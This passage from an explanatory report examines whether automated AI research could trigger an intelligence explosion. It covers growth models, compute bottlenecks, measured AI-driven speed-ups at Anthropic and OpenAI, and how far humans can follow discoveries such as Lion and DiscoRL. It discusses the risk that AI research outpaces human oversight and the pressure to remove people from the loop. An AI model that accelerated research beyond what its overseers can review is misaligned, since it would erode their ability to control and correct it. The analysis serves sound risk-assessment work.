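If λ = 0.75 and β = 0.5, then λ/β = 1.5. Each doubling of A raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.25, or about 19%, so the next doubling takes 16% less time. If the first doubling takes a year, infinitely many doublings would fit into 6.3 years, so some other limit has to stop the acceleration before then.

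### Adding experiment compute

AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas. A simple way to include this is

R = L^α × C^(1−α)

where L is AI labour, C is experiment compute, and α is the weight of labour. If L rises in proportion to A while C stays fixed, then R rises only in proportion to A^α, and the growth rate is proportional to

A^(αλ − β)

With the compute limit, growth speeds up only if αλ/β is greater than 1. Returns to research of λ/β = 1.5 produced an explosion without the limit, but with α = 0.5, αλ/β is 0.75, so growth slows.

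This formula may still be too generous, because it lets labour make up for any shortage of compute. With enough AI researchers, R could become as large as one likes even if they shared a single chip. A more general formula is

R = [α L^ρ + (1−α) C^ρ]^(1/ρ)

L and C are both set to 1 at today's levels. As ρ approaches zero, this formula becomes the earlier one. When ρ is negative, labour and compute substitute poorly for each other, and R cannot exceed (1−α)^(1/ρ) however large L becomes.

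In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought calculates that if ρ is −0.2, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress by about 30 times. With α = 0.5 and λ = 1, the formula above gives 32. Economists usually report the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), which is 0.83 when ρ is −0.2. That is the top of the range in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). The paper's central value of 0.61 corresponds to a ρ of −0.64 and a maximum speed-up of about three times. Its range draws on models of the wider economy, which may not describe AI research well.

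The table shows how long successive doublings of software efficiency would take with λ = 0.75 and β = 0.5, except in the second row, where λ and β are equal. The first doubling is assumed to take a year in every row, so the table compares only how the pace changes afterwards.

| Case | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research input rises with A, λ/β = 1.5 | 6 months | 2.5 months | 5.2 years |
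| Research input rises with A, λ/β = 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| Fixed compute, α = 0.5, αλ/β = 0.75 | 17 months | 26 months | 15.2 years |
| Research input has reached its ceiling | 4 years | 22.6 years | 75 years |

Companies also keep buying chips, so C does not stay fixed for long. Suppose that labour and experiment compute both grew at a rate n before automation. With λ/β = 1.5, software efficiency grew at 1.5n. After automation, labour depends on A while compute still grows at n, and the growth rate of A settles where

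g = λ(1−α)n / (β − αλ)

With the same numbers as before, this is 3n. Progress becomes twice as fast and stays that way, even though αλ/β is only 0.75, too low for an explosion. A research process can therefore stay below the threshold for an explosion and still move much faster than its overseers are used to.

### Do better algorithms make experiments cheaper?

The strongest reply to the compute bottleneck argument is that software progress also reduces the compute each experiment needs. Forethought notes that better algorithms have historically made both experiments and training runs more efficient. If an experiment needs half as much compute, a company can run twice as many on the same chips. The useful amount of C then rises with A, as L does, and the condition for acceleration is again λ/β > 1.

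Better algorithms let a company run more experiments on the same compute only if the experiments can stay small. If a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as the company's largest training run, a better algorithm produces a better model from that run, but each experiment still takes as much compute as before, so the company can't run more of them.

Josephson, who manages research at the University of Chicago's XLab, reports in a guest post for Epoch AI's newsletter that the algorithmic improvements with the largest effect at scale take the most compute to find and validate. That fits the trouble with transfer in Anthropic's April study. But Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones. More research could improve these predictions,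 and automated researchers could do much of that work.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to settle the question with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They fitted two versions of the formula with ρ, and found that labour can replace compute fairly easily in one, but that a company needs the two in nearly fixed proportions in the other. According to Chan, Winter and colleagues, an intelligence explosion looks impossible on these data if experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs.

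Four companies over ten years provide little data for such a difficult estimate. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could randomly give research teams different amounts of labour and compute, and measure each team's progress. A cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would be subjective, but they would address the disputed parameter directly.

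### Amdahl's law and the tasks that stay slow

Compute is not the only thing that could hold back automated research. Some tasks may remain slow because AI does them badly or because they simply take time. Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the effect on the whole project. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast, the total speed-up is

1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

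Suppose AI speeds up 90% of the work on a project. Making that part ten times as fast makes the whole project 5.3 times as fast, and making it 1,000 times as fast makes the project 9.9 times as fast. The speed-up can never exceed ten, because the remaining 10% takes as long as before. This is the formula for labour and compute with ρ = −1.

Chan, Winter and colleagues note that training runs can take three months or more. If a new model takes six months to develop and half of that is the main training run, making everything else instantaneous would only halve the development time. A company could partly avoid the wait by further training a finished model, or by using more efficient methods to reach the same ability sooner. It is unknown how much time either approach could save.

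The law also applies to the parts of an algorithm. Cunningham and colleagues consider two necessary processes whose computing requirements add up, only one of which AI can improve. Progress is fast at first, then stalls as the other process comes to account for most of the computing, a pattern they call a growth spurt. Some parts also have a natural limit. A kernel that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as in making a finished model run faster, and less with architectures, where checking takes many. A rapid series of kernel improvements would therefore be poor evidence that AI research as a whole will keep accelerating.

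But the share of work that AI can do is not fixed, and when it rises from 90% to 99%, the maximum speedup under Amdahl's law rises from 10 times to 100 times. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite theoretical work in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research leads to an explosion despite such bottlenecks. They also concede that nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate. This dispute is about p and how quickly it rises, whereas the compute dispute is about α, ρ and whether C grows with A.

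### Estimates of the returns to research

The case for taking an explosion seriously relies mainly on the ratio λ/β. Chan, Winter and colleagues, who include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, cite estimates that Epoch AI published in 2025. The central values for three areas of AI research are between 1.2 and 1.9. If the ratio stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

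That calculation leaves out the cost of experiments. According to one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. If companies divide their budgets efficiently, each input's share of spending indicates its weight in research, so α would be roughly one third. Multiplying 1.2 and 1.9 by one third gives 0.4 and 0.63, both well below the threshold. The same estimates of λ/β imply an explosion if experiments become cheaper as algorithms improve, and a slowdown if they don't.

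Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* simulates what happens after AI can do all the research. It concludes that overall AI progress could easily be more than three times as fast over one year, and possibly more than ten times, but not 30 times without a major change in how AI works. Three years of AI progress in one year would take six years' worth of software progress, because the simulations hold compute constant and software has recently supplied only about half of overall progress. The initial speed-up is a separate assumption from λ/β, so a large jump at the moment of automation could strain oversight even if progress later slowed.

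Cunningham and colleagues avoid the assumption of full automation by asking how much a slightly better model helps researchers now. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

returns to research × extra research input per index point × index points gained from better algorithms > 1

Software efficiency and research input have both roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set the returns to research at 1. The last term is about 6.5, because multiplying training compute by e (about 2.7) adds about 6.5 points to the index. The middle term, the gain in research productivity from each extra point, must therefore be at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching models made its research 15%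 more productive.

One estimate is that each point gained by AI models raises productivity by about 9%. Anthropic's best models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Opus 4.8, and its engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive, which is about 9% per point, compounded. At 15% per point, productivity would have risen more than ninefold. The true figure is probably lower than 9%, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and engineering is only one part of research.

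The comparison offers limited reassurance because the threshold depends on uncertain growth estimates. The paper also lists an estimate that software efficiency grows tenfold each year. With research input still tripling, the returns to research would be about 2.1, and the threshold would drop to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. Another estimate, that pretraining efficiency for the largest models grows 2.5-fold each year, would raise the threshold to about 18%. Research input may also be growing faster than the calculation assumes, which would mean lower returns and a higher threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

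The 9% is also an average over more than a year, during which AI became much more useful to researchers. Cunningham and colleagues think the benefit of each additional point is rising, so the current value could be higher. In a note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham, two of the paper's nine economists, conclude that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. METR has measured faster progress this year, but extra chips and staff could have produced it without a strong feedback loop.

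Nathan Lambert is more sceptical. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, he accepts that AI is transforming engineering and research jobs and making many formidable technical problems easier, but he does not expect a fast takeoff. In terms of the model, each trip around the loop would produce a smaller improvement than the one before, so the product of the three terms would stay below 1. Lambert and Forethought can agree that AI already helps to build better AI, but they disagree about whether that help grows faster than the remaining problems get harder.

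The loop could also speed up only some abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. The condition for accelerating software efficiency includes only the narrow ones. AI could therefore become extremely good at optimising code and training methods while making little difference to most businesses. That would weaken predictions of explosive economic growth but do little to ease the worry about oversight, which is about how fast AI research moves.

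The same paper describes a slower feedback loop, in which more capable AI brings in revenue or investment that pays for more chips and data, which make AI more capable still. This would ease the limit on compute for experiments, but companies cannot expand factories and data centres as quickly as they can update software. Outsiders could also see the acceleration more easily, because new data centres are harder to hide than new algorithms.

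### What AI researchers expect

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, held in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

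Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at programming, then takes over parts of research, and finally runs whole projects, but they disagreed about what would happen next. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at leading companies. The company researchers might be better informed because they can see unpublished results, but they might also be too optimistic because their employers are investing heavily in automated research.

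The sample doesn't represent AI researchers as a whole. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and about one in seven agreed to take part. They found some invitees by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion", and others through professional contacts, including a training programme for AI safety researchers. People who already considered the subject important were therefore more likely to take part. The interviews also predate most of the progress in AI research agents described in earlier sections. Four participants expected AI to move from tasks of one or two hours to research projects of more than 40 hours, roughly the task length recent models already manage.

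The definition that Field and colleagues gave participants also blurs the distinction between exponential and faster-than-exponential growth, which is central to the growth model. It describes AI building better AI "faster and better than the last time", resulting in exponential growth. But growth is exponential when software efficiency doubles at regular intervals, which happens when λ/β equals 1. If each doubling arrives sooner than the last, growth is faster than exponential. Two participants could therefore both have accepted an intelligence explosion as plausible while one expected progress to continue at a steady rate and the other expected it to accelerate without limit.

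In an August 2025 METR study, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, participants estimated the chance that effective compute, which combines chips with software efficiency, would grow three times as fast by 2029. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters, who have excellent records of prediction. In May 2026, Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Clark's forecast is about automation, so it can come true even if αλ/β is below 1 and progress then slows.

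Better estimates of these parameters would have to come mostly from the companies, which know how they divide their spending between people, experiments and AI labour. Seventeen of the 25 researchers Field and colleagues interviewed expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve their most capable research systems for internal use. If they did, outsiders would have less evidence about the loop just as measuring it became more important.

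## How much AI speeds up AI research today

The growth model requires data on how much AI already helps the people who build it. In 2026, AI companies and outside evaluators published many such figures, with reported increases from 1.1-fold to 124-fold. The figures vary this much mostly because they measure different things.

### From faster tasks to faster progress

Four quantities are easy to mix up:

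- *Output per person* is how much one person produces in a given time, such as lines of code or finished experiments.
- *Task speed* is how quickly a person finishes a particular task with AI, compared with doing it alone.
- *Research speed* is how quickly a company finds better training methods. In the growth model, this is the growth rate of software efficiency.
- *The speed of capability progress* is how quickly the models themselves get better, which also depends on how much compute goes into training them.

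Suppose a researcher spends 40% of the working day writing code, and AI makes coding ten times as fast. If the researcher still codes for 40% of the day, code output rises tenfold. But a project with the same mix of work as before takes 64% of the time it used to, so projects go only 1.56 times as fast. If everyone in the company speeds up by that much, while compute for experiments stays the same and counts as much as labour, research speeds up by the square root of 1.56, or 1.25 times. If better methods supplied half of capability progress and extra training compute the other half, the models improve 1.13 times as fast.

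| Quantity | Speed-up in this example |
|---|---|
| Code per person | 10 |
| Speed of a coding task | 10 |
| Speed of a whole project | 1.6 |
| Research speed | 1.25 |
| Capability progress | 1.13 |

AI also changes which tasks people choose to do. Anthropic reports that Claude made more than 800 fixes in April 2026 to reduce one class of errors. The supervising engineer thought this work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic gives it as an example of work that nobody would have done without AI, so the large gain in speed on this task doesn't mean that AI saved four years of work.

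METR tried to separate speed from value in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median increase in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. Even these figures may be too high, because METR found in an early 2025 experiment that people overestimated AI's effect on their working time by 40 percentage points on average. METR's own employees, who know about that result, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR was able to check the public output of two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating.

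Anthropic's staff surveys have the same weakness. In a poll of 130 research employees in March 2026, the median respondent estimated a fourfold increase in output with Claude Mythos Preview, one of the company's largest models. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) criticised an earlier survey for its small sample, its coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter test, serial labour acceleration. A company has a fourfold acceleration if it would be just as happy to give up AI in exchange for its technical staff doing everything, including thinking and meetings, four times as fast. The essay considers it very unlikely that Anthropic's models had reached that level.

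A more modest gain is easier to defend. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Thomas Kwa argues in one of METR's *Notes* that, on standard economic assumptions, this means coding agents at least double an individual researcher's contribution. For example, if code has a weight of one third in a researcher's work and everything else stays the same, eight times as much code multiplies total output by the cube root of eight, which is two.

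### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence on capability progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. The scores covered unreleased models, which METR did not test itself, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

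The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval does not cover every source of uncertainty. Other analyses of the scores gave results between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave an estimate of 1.4. To explain the lower figure, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors. Overall, METR judges that progress has roughly doubled, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

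That judgement applies only to well-specified tasks, which software or a language model can grade. Progress on messier work could be slower. Scores on many of Anthropic's benchmarks are also close to the maximum, which makes further gains harder to measure.

The result depends partly on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could be explained by Mythos being a single large step, with no change in the underlying pace. The newer internal models don't fit that explanation. Mowshowitz also reports that METR's team had not expected much acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. These low expectations make it less likely that the researchers found a doubling because they were looking for one.

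Outsiders cannot check the central conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it did so to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. The AECI analysis is the part that Anthropic let METR publish, and other evidence may have done more to persuade METR. METR took no payment, but it received free use of Anthropic's models. One member of the team had also declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

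METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", a threshold in its safety policy. Brinsa reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. According to the Associated Press story *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR concluded that the public version understated the acceleration.

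### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

Faster progress supports the third premise only if AI is causing it. METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, as estimated, then AI accounts for about 0.7 of that, and progress without AI would be about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It is much less certain about the 80%, and it thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

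The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that a change in training methods may explain recent speedups in AI progress. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. Coding agents were too weak at the time to explain that speedup. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar amount in late 2025. If this was the same change in training arriving a year later, AI assistance may have had little to do with it. According to nostalgebraist, progress at the industry's leading edge has not doubled in speed twice.

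METR may have seen evidence against this explanation in the algorithmic progress data that Anthropic redacted, but the public cannot tell. A new training method introduced once should produce a steeper but straight line, as it seems to have done at OpenAI. But if AI assistance is responsible, the line should keep getting steeper as the assistants improve.

A year of noisy scores is too little to distinguish a steady, faster pace from a one-off jump followed by a smaller speedup. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that the scores also fit a sudden jump when Mythos arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. Suppose the index used to rise 15 points a year. At 1.9 times that pace, it would gain about 29 points in a year. A one-off jump of five points plus a slope of 24 points a year would produce the same gain. In the following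 year, however, the index would gain 29 points in the first case and 24 in the second. dprkay suspects that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 and only recently reached twice the old pace.

Hiring is another possible cause. By dprkay's count, two of the 11 Anthropic researchers quoted in METR's assessment mentioned it, one as the most important factor.

The evidence therefore supports part of the third premise. Progress at one leading company has very probably sped up, and AI is a likely cause. It is still uncertain whether each improvement now shortens the wait for the next, because a single lasting increase in speed would have produced much the same data so far.

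### Cotra's inference to tenfold researcher speed

If AI has doubled the speed of capability progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026) calculates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starting with the last row of the table above and working upwards, with an assumption at each step. Cotra is a METR employee but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

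1. *Progress has doubled, mostly because of AI.* Cotra takes this from METR.

2. *The extra progress comes from better methods.* Capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, so the growth rates of the two add up. If each supplied half of the earlier progress and compute still grows at its old rate, progress in methods has to triple, since 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2. If methods supplied two thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, to allow for doubt about the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it.

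3. *Labour and experiment compute matter equally.* Research speed then rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to rise by the square of 2 to 3, which is 4 to 9.

4. *Improvements get harder to find.* The human workforce is growing no faster than before, so AI has to contribute more and more just to maintain the new pace. If the next improvements need 20% more research input, for example, labour has to rise by a further factor of 1.2², or 1.44. A sevenfold speed-up would then have to become tenfold.

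Cotra estimates that what Redwood Research calls serial labour acceleration is roughly ten, and describes the figure as very uncertain. A value of ten means that researchers get as much done as if they had ten days for every calendar day. This differs from giving each researcher the output of a team of ten, because ten people duplicate work and have to coordinate.

The result depends heavily on the starting figure. The table repeats the second and third steps for several of METR's estimates, on the assumption that AI caused 80% of the acceleration and that methods supplied half of earlier progress. It leaves out the fourth step.

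| Capability progress compared with before | Part due to AI | Progress in methods | Researcher speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times (lowest analysis) | 1.08 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 1.4 times (all developers) | 1.32 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 1.9 times (main estimate) | 1.72 | 2.4 | 6.0 |
| 2.8 times (top of the interval) | 2.44 | 3.9 | 15 |

The weight of labour matters just as much. If it is one third, as the share of salaries in the cost of training suggests, the third step cubes the speed-up in methods instead of squaring it, so progress 2.5 times as fast requires about 16 times as much labour. The formula in which labour and compute substitute poorly for each other requires about 30 times as much labour for the same progress when ρ is −0.64, the central value in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Even Anthropic's staff don't report an increase in labour that large, so a real doubling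 of progress would be some evidence against a compute bottleneck that tight, although experiments that need less compute could also explain the difference.

Cotra cites informal reports from Anthropic's staff that internal models currently speed them up about 12 times. These reports support Cotra's view less than they appear to, because the staff may be describing gains in speed rather than value. In METR's survey, the median gain in value was between about a half and two thirds of the median gain in speed. If Anthropic's staff are also reporting speed, their 12 would mean a gain in value of about 6 to 8. This is close to the table's 6.0 for METR's main estimate, but with so many uncertain steps, the match could easily be a coincidence.

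Cotra also warns that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, but the doubling alone does not show that it will compound. Lorica (2026) emphasises in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted METR's details about bottlenecks, and finding no obstacle is weaker evidence of compounding than measuring a steadily increasing pace.

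### What the companies measure themselves

Most other figures measure an earlier step in the progression from tasks to capability. Anthropic published several in *When AI builds itself*. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May 2026, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. This share doesn't measure how much faster the company works, since some of the code may be unimportant and people may spend the time they save on reviewing it. Anthropic says the eightfold rise in code per engineer almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity, not quality.

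In Anthropic's test of making training code run faster, Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about three times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach four times. The test is a small version of a search loop, so it is good evidence that AI has become much better at improving a fixed score. But the 52-times speed-up applies to the finished code, not research, and it depends on how inefficient the starting code was. AlphaEvolve's gain was 23% on a kernel that Google's engineers had already worked on.

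Anthropic also tested whether Claude can choose the next step in a research session. It collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the researcher or the model had made the better choice. Opus 4.5 won 51% of the comparisons in November 2025, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

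Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong, so these numbers don't show that Claude has better judgement than researchers. A mediocre chess player would also beat a grandmaster's choice fairly often if the test included only the grandmaster's mistakes. The improvement between models is more informative, but with 129 moments, chance could shift each percentage by about eight points either way.

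OpenAI's figures mostly describe how much its researchers use agents. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. According to Long Yue's (2026) summary of the underlying data for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, by mid-August the research department's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday, and the median researcher's agents produced 124 times as much text as in December 2025.

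The first figure measures running time, although *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) describes it as three days' work by agents for each day's work by people. One agent running around the clock for each researcher would produce a ratio of three, however little it achieved. The 124-fold increase measures the amount of text, and the agents may have produced much of it in failed attempts.

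The number of experiments per researcher is a closer measure of research speed. In August it reached its highest level since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. OpenAI cautions that its computing power also grew considerably over that period, so agents may not account for all of the increase. It also doesn't expect overall progress to keep up with these measures. OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), adds OpenAI ECI, the company's own capability index, which is the closest of OpenAI's measures to capability progress itself. Like AECI, it can show that progress has sped up but not why.

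### Choosing experiments and making discoveries

Running more experiments helps less if they are badly chosen. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested how well AI chooses them. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, either a model or a human expert designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent did the programming for both. Claude Opus 5.5 used experiment compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 experts. AI's efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, which implies that the best model at that time was about a quarter as efficient as the best human attempt.

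This result matters for the compute bottleneck because a company that learns 2.3 times as much from each GPU-hour in effect has 2.3 times as much compute for experiments. With equal weights for labour and compute, research would go about 1.5 times as fast even without extra labour. The comparison also puts the AI at a disadvantage, because it matches one model against the best of many people on each task.

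TasteVal cannot show whether AI would choose the right problems, because the researchers supplied the tasks. It also has only eight tasks, and a company's most valuable experiments may be much larger than those in a test. In the shadow evaluations, where agents ran whole projects for six days, Opus 4.8 abandoned its best ideas too early. Opus 5.5 is newer and may have better judgement, but long projects also give an agent many more chances to go wrong.

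If AI has greatly accelerated research, more discoveries should appear. *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (August 2026), by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR, looks for such an increase in public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. This approach measures results instead of activity, and it does not rely on anyone's impression of their own productivity.

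Public records, however, leave out the discoveries that matter most to the third premise. Companies keep their best training methods secret, as Anthropic's redactions illustrate, so research inside a company could double in speed without changing the public record. A rise in public discoveries could mean either that AI had made researchers faster or that more people had started looking. A simple count also gives a minor bug the same weight as a major theorem. The data stop in the summer of 2026, and Kinniment and colleagues found in November that the abilities most relevant to AI research were still improving rapidly.

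### Acceleration with people in charge

None of these studies measures how fast an unattended search would improve leading AI models. At Anthropic and OpenAI, people still choose the goals and decide which results to use. Chan and Huamani quote METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training. But Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggested this could change soon. According to Long Yue, decisions about what to work on and whether to continue make up only a small share of what agents produce at OpenAI.

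An unattended search could be faster than this because it would never wait for a person, or slower because nobody would notice when it was pursuing the wrong goal. Amazon's cataloguing agent made most of its progress alone and then stalled until people redirected it. A company that removed its researchers today might therefore make fewer improvements even if it ran more experiments.

The acceleration nevertheless gives companies a growing reason to remove people from the research process. Suppose deciding and checking used to take 5% of a researcher's time, AI has not sped up this part, and the researcher now finishes projects ten times as fast. Deciding and checking then take up half of each project, and handing them to an equally good AI that worked almost instantly would nearly double the speed again. OpenAI similarly expects that its researchers will spend more of their time on the tasks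 that are hardest to automate, and that these tasks may become the next bottleneck. Much of the time a company could save by automating further would then be time people spend understanding and controlling the rest of the research.

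## What it means that people cannot follow a discovery

The fourth premise of the worry is that people cannot follow what a search finds. The premise needs a more exact meaning, because following a discovery could mean knowing that it works or understanding why. An engineer can measure a new optimizer's gain without knowing where it comes from, and a company can adopt the optimizer whether or not the engineer can explain it.

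### Four levels of following a result

| Level | For a training method | For a mathematical proof |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm that it works | Someone other than the searcher measures the gain on new seeds and unseen tests. | A checker accepts every step, and people agree that the statement means what it should. |
| Reproduce it | Someone builds the method from a description and gets the same gain. | A mathematician can write out the argument without copying it. |
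| Explain why it works | Someone identifies the parts that produce the gain, and experiments support the account. | Someone identifies the main ideas and shows why they are enough. |
| Predict where it fails | Someone says in advance on which models or data the gain will disappear, and is right. | Someone can say which related problems the method cannot solve, and why. |

Rerunning the searcher's own code only confirms a result. To reproduce it, a person has to know what the method consists of. People usually confirm a result first, then reproduce it, then explain the method, and then learn where it fails, but engineers sometimes learn from experience where a method fails long before anyone explains it.

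Oversight depends most on the last level, predicting where a method fails, because people who cannot do this don't know what to test before they use the method in the next model.

### Too much, too fast or too hard

People can fail to follow a search for three reasons. There may be too much output to review in the hours available, even though the reviewers could understand any single result. The output may come so fast that people have to approve a change, or build on it, before they have finished studying it. Or a single result may be so hard to understand that even a specialist with plenty of time can't explain it.

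Volume, speed and difficulty need different remedies. More reviewers help with volume but much less with speed, because one person often has to understand a whole method, and ten people can't do that in a tenth of the time. A slower schedule would help with speed. If the content is too hard, neither remedy is enough, and people need new concepts or years of training.

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) expect the volume of AI-produced work to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts cannot understand. Speed can make this problem worse, since people review carelessly under time pressure.

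### Lion, an optimizer that people could simplify

Xiangning Chen and colleagues at Google found the optimizer Lion with an evolutionary program search and described it in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023). With typical settings, it makes these changes at every step:

```
direction  = sign(0.9 × m + 0.1 × gradient)
parameters = parameters − η × (direction + λ × parameters)
m          = 0.99 × m + 0.01 × gradient
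```

Here m is a running average of past gradients, η is the learning rate, and λ sets how strongly the rule pulls parameters towards zero. The sign function keeps only whether a number is positive or negative, so apart from that pull, every parameter moves by the same amount.

The search produced a messier program. It divided m by the square root of m × m, a roundabout way of taking the sign of m, and calculated a hyperbolic cosine that no later step used. The researchers removed the redundant steps by hand and dropped others after checking that doing so did not worsen the results.

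Lion's update rule is short enough for anyone to reproduce, and its form made it possible to explain. If a parameter grows beyond 1/λ, the pull towards zero is greater than 1 and outweighs the direction term, so the parameter shrinks whatever the gradient is. About eight months after Lion appeared, Lizhang Chen and colleagues proved that Lion minimises the loss while keeping every parameter between −1/λ and 1/λ. The proof explains what Lion does, but not fully why it sometimes beats Adam. Lion's discoverers had already found in experiments that its advantage shrinks when each step uses only a few training examples.

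### DiscoRL, a rule stored in a neural network

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards by following an update rule, which people normally write as a formula. In DiscoRL, published in *Nature* in 2025, Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the formula with a separate neural network. This network takes in the agent's predictions, actions and rewards, and produces targets that the agent learns to match. The researchers trained the network on many agents playing Atari games, adjusting it so that agents that followed its targets earned more reward.

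The resulting rule beat the best existing ones on those games and also worked well on games it had not been trained on. Other researchers can confirm this by running the published network. They can also repeat the training, but they would get different parameters and therefore a different rule.

Oh and colleagues could explain some of what the network had learned. For example, some of the agent's predictions rose shortly before large rewards or changes in how certain the agent was about what to do. But their analysis stopped well short of a formula, and without one it is hard to predict which tasks the rule will fail on. The difficulty comes from the rule's form rather than from volume or speed, since researchers have had one fixed rule to study since 2025.

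### A thousand readable changes

Suppose a search produces a thousand small edits to a training program, and a competent engineer can explain each one in ten minutes. Working through them all would take about 167 hours, or a month of work. The engineer would then understand every edit but still not know their combined effect.

A thousand edits form 499,500 pairs. Testing each pair in a five-minute run would take 41,625 GPU-hours, without covering larger combinations. Removing one edit at a time takes only a thousand runs, but it misses edits that duplicate each other, because removing either one makes no difference while the other remains. Edits do interact in practice. In Prime Intellect's speedrun, Fable 5 found changes that hurt separately but helped as a pair.

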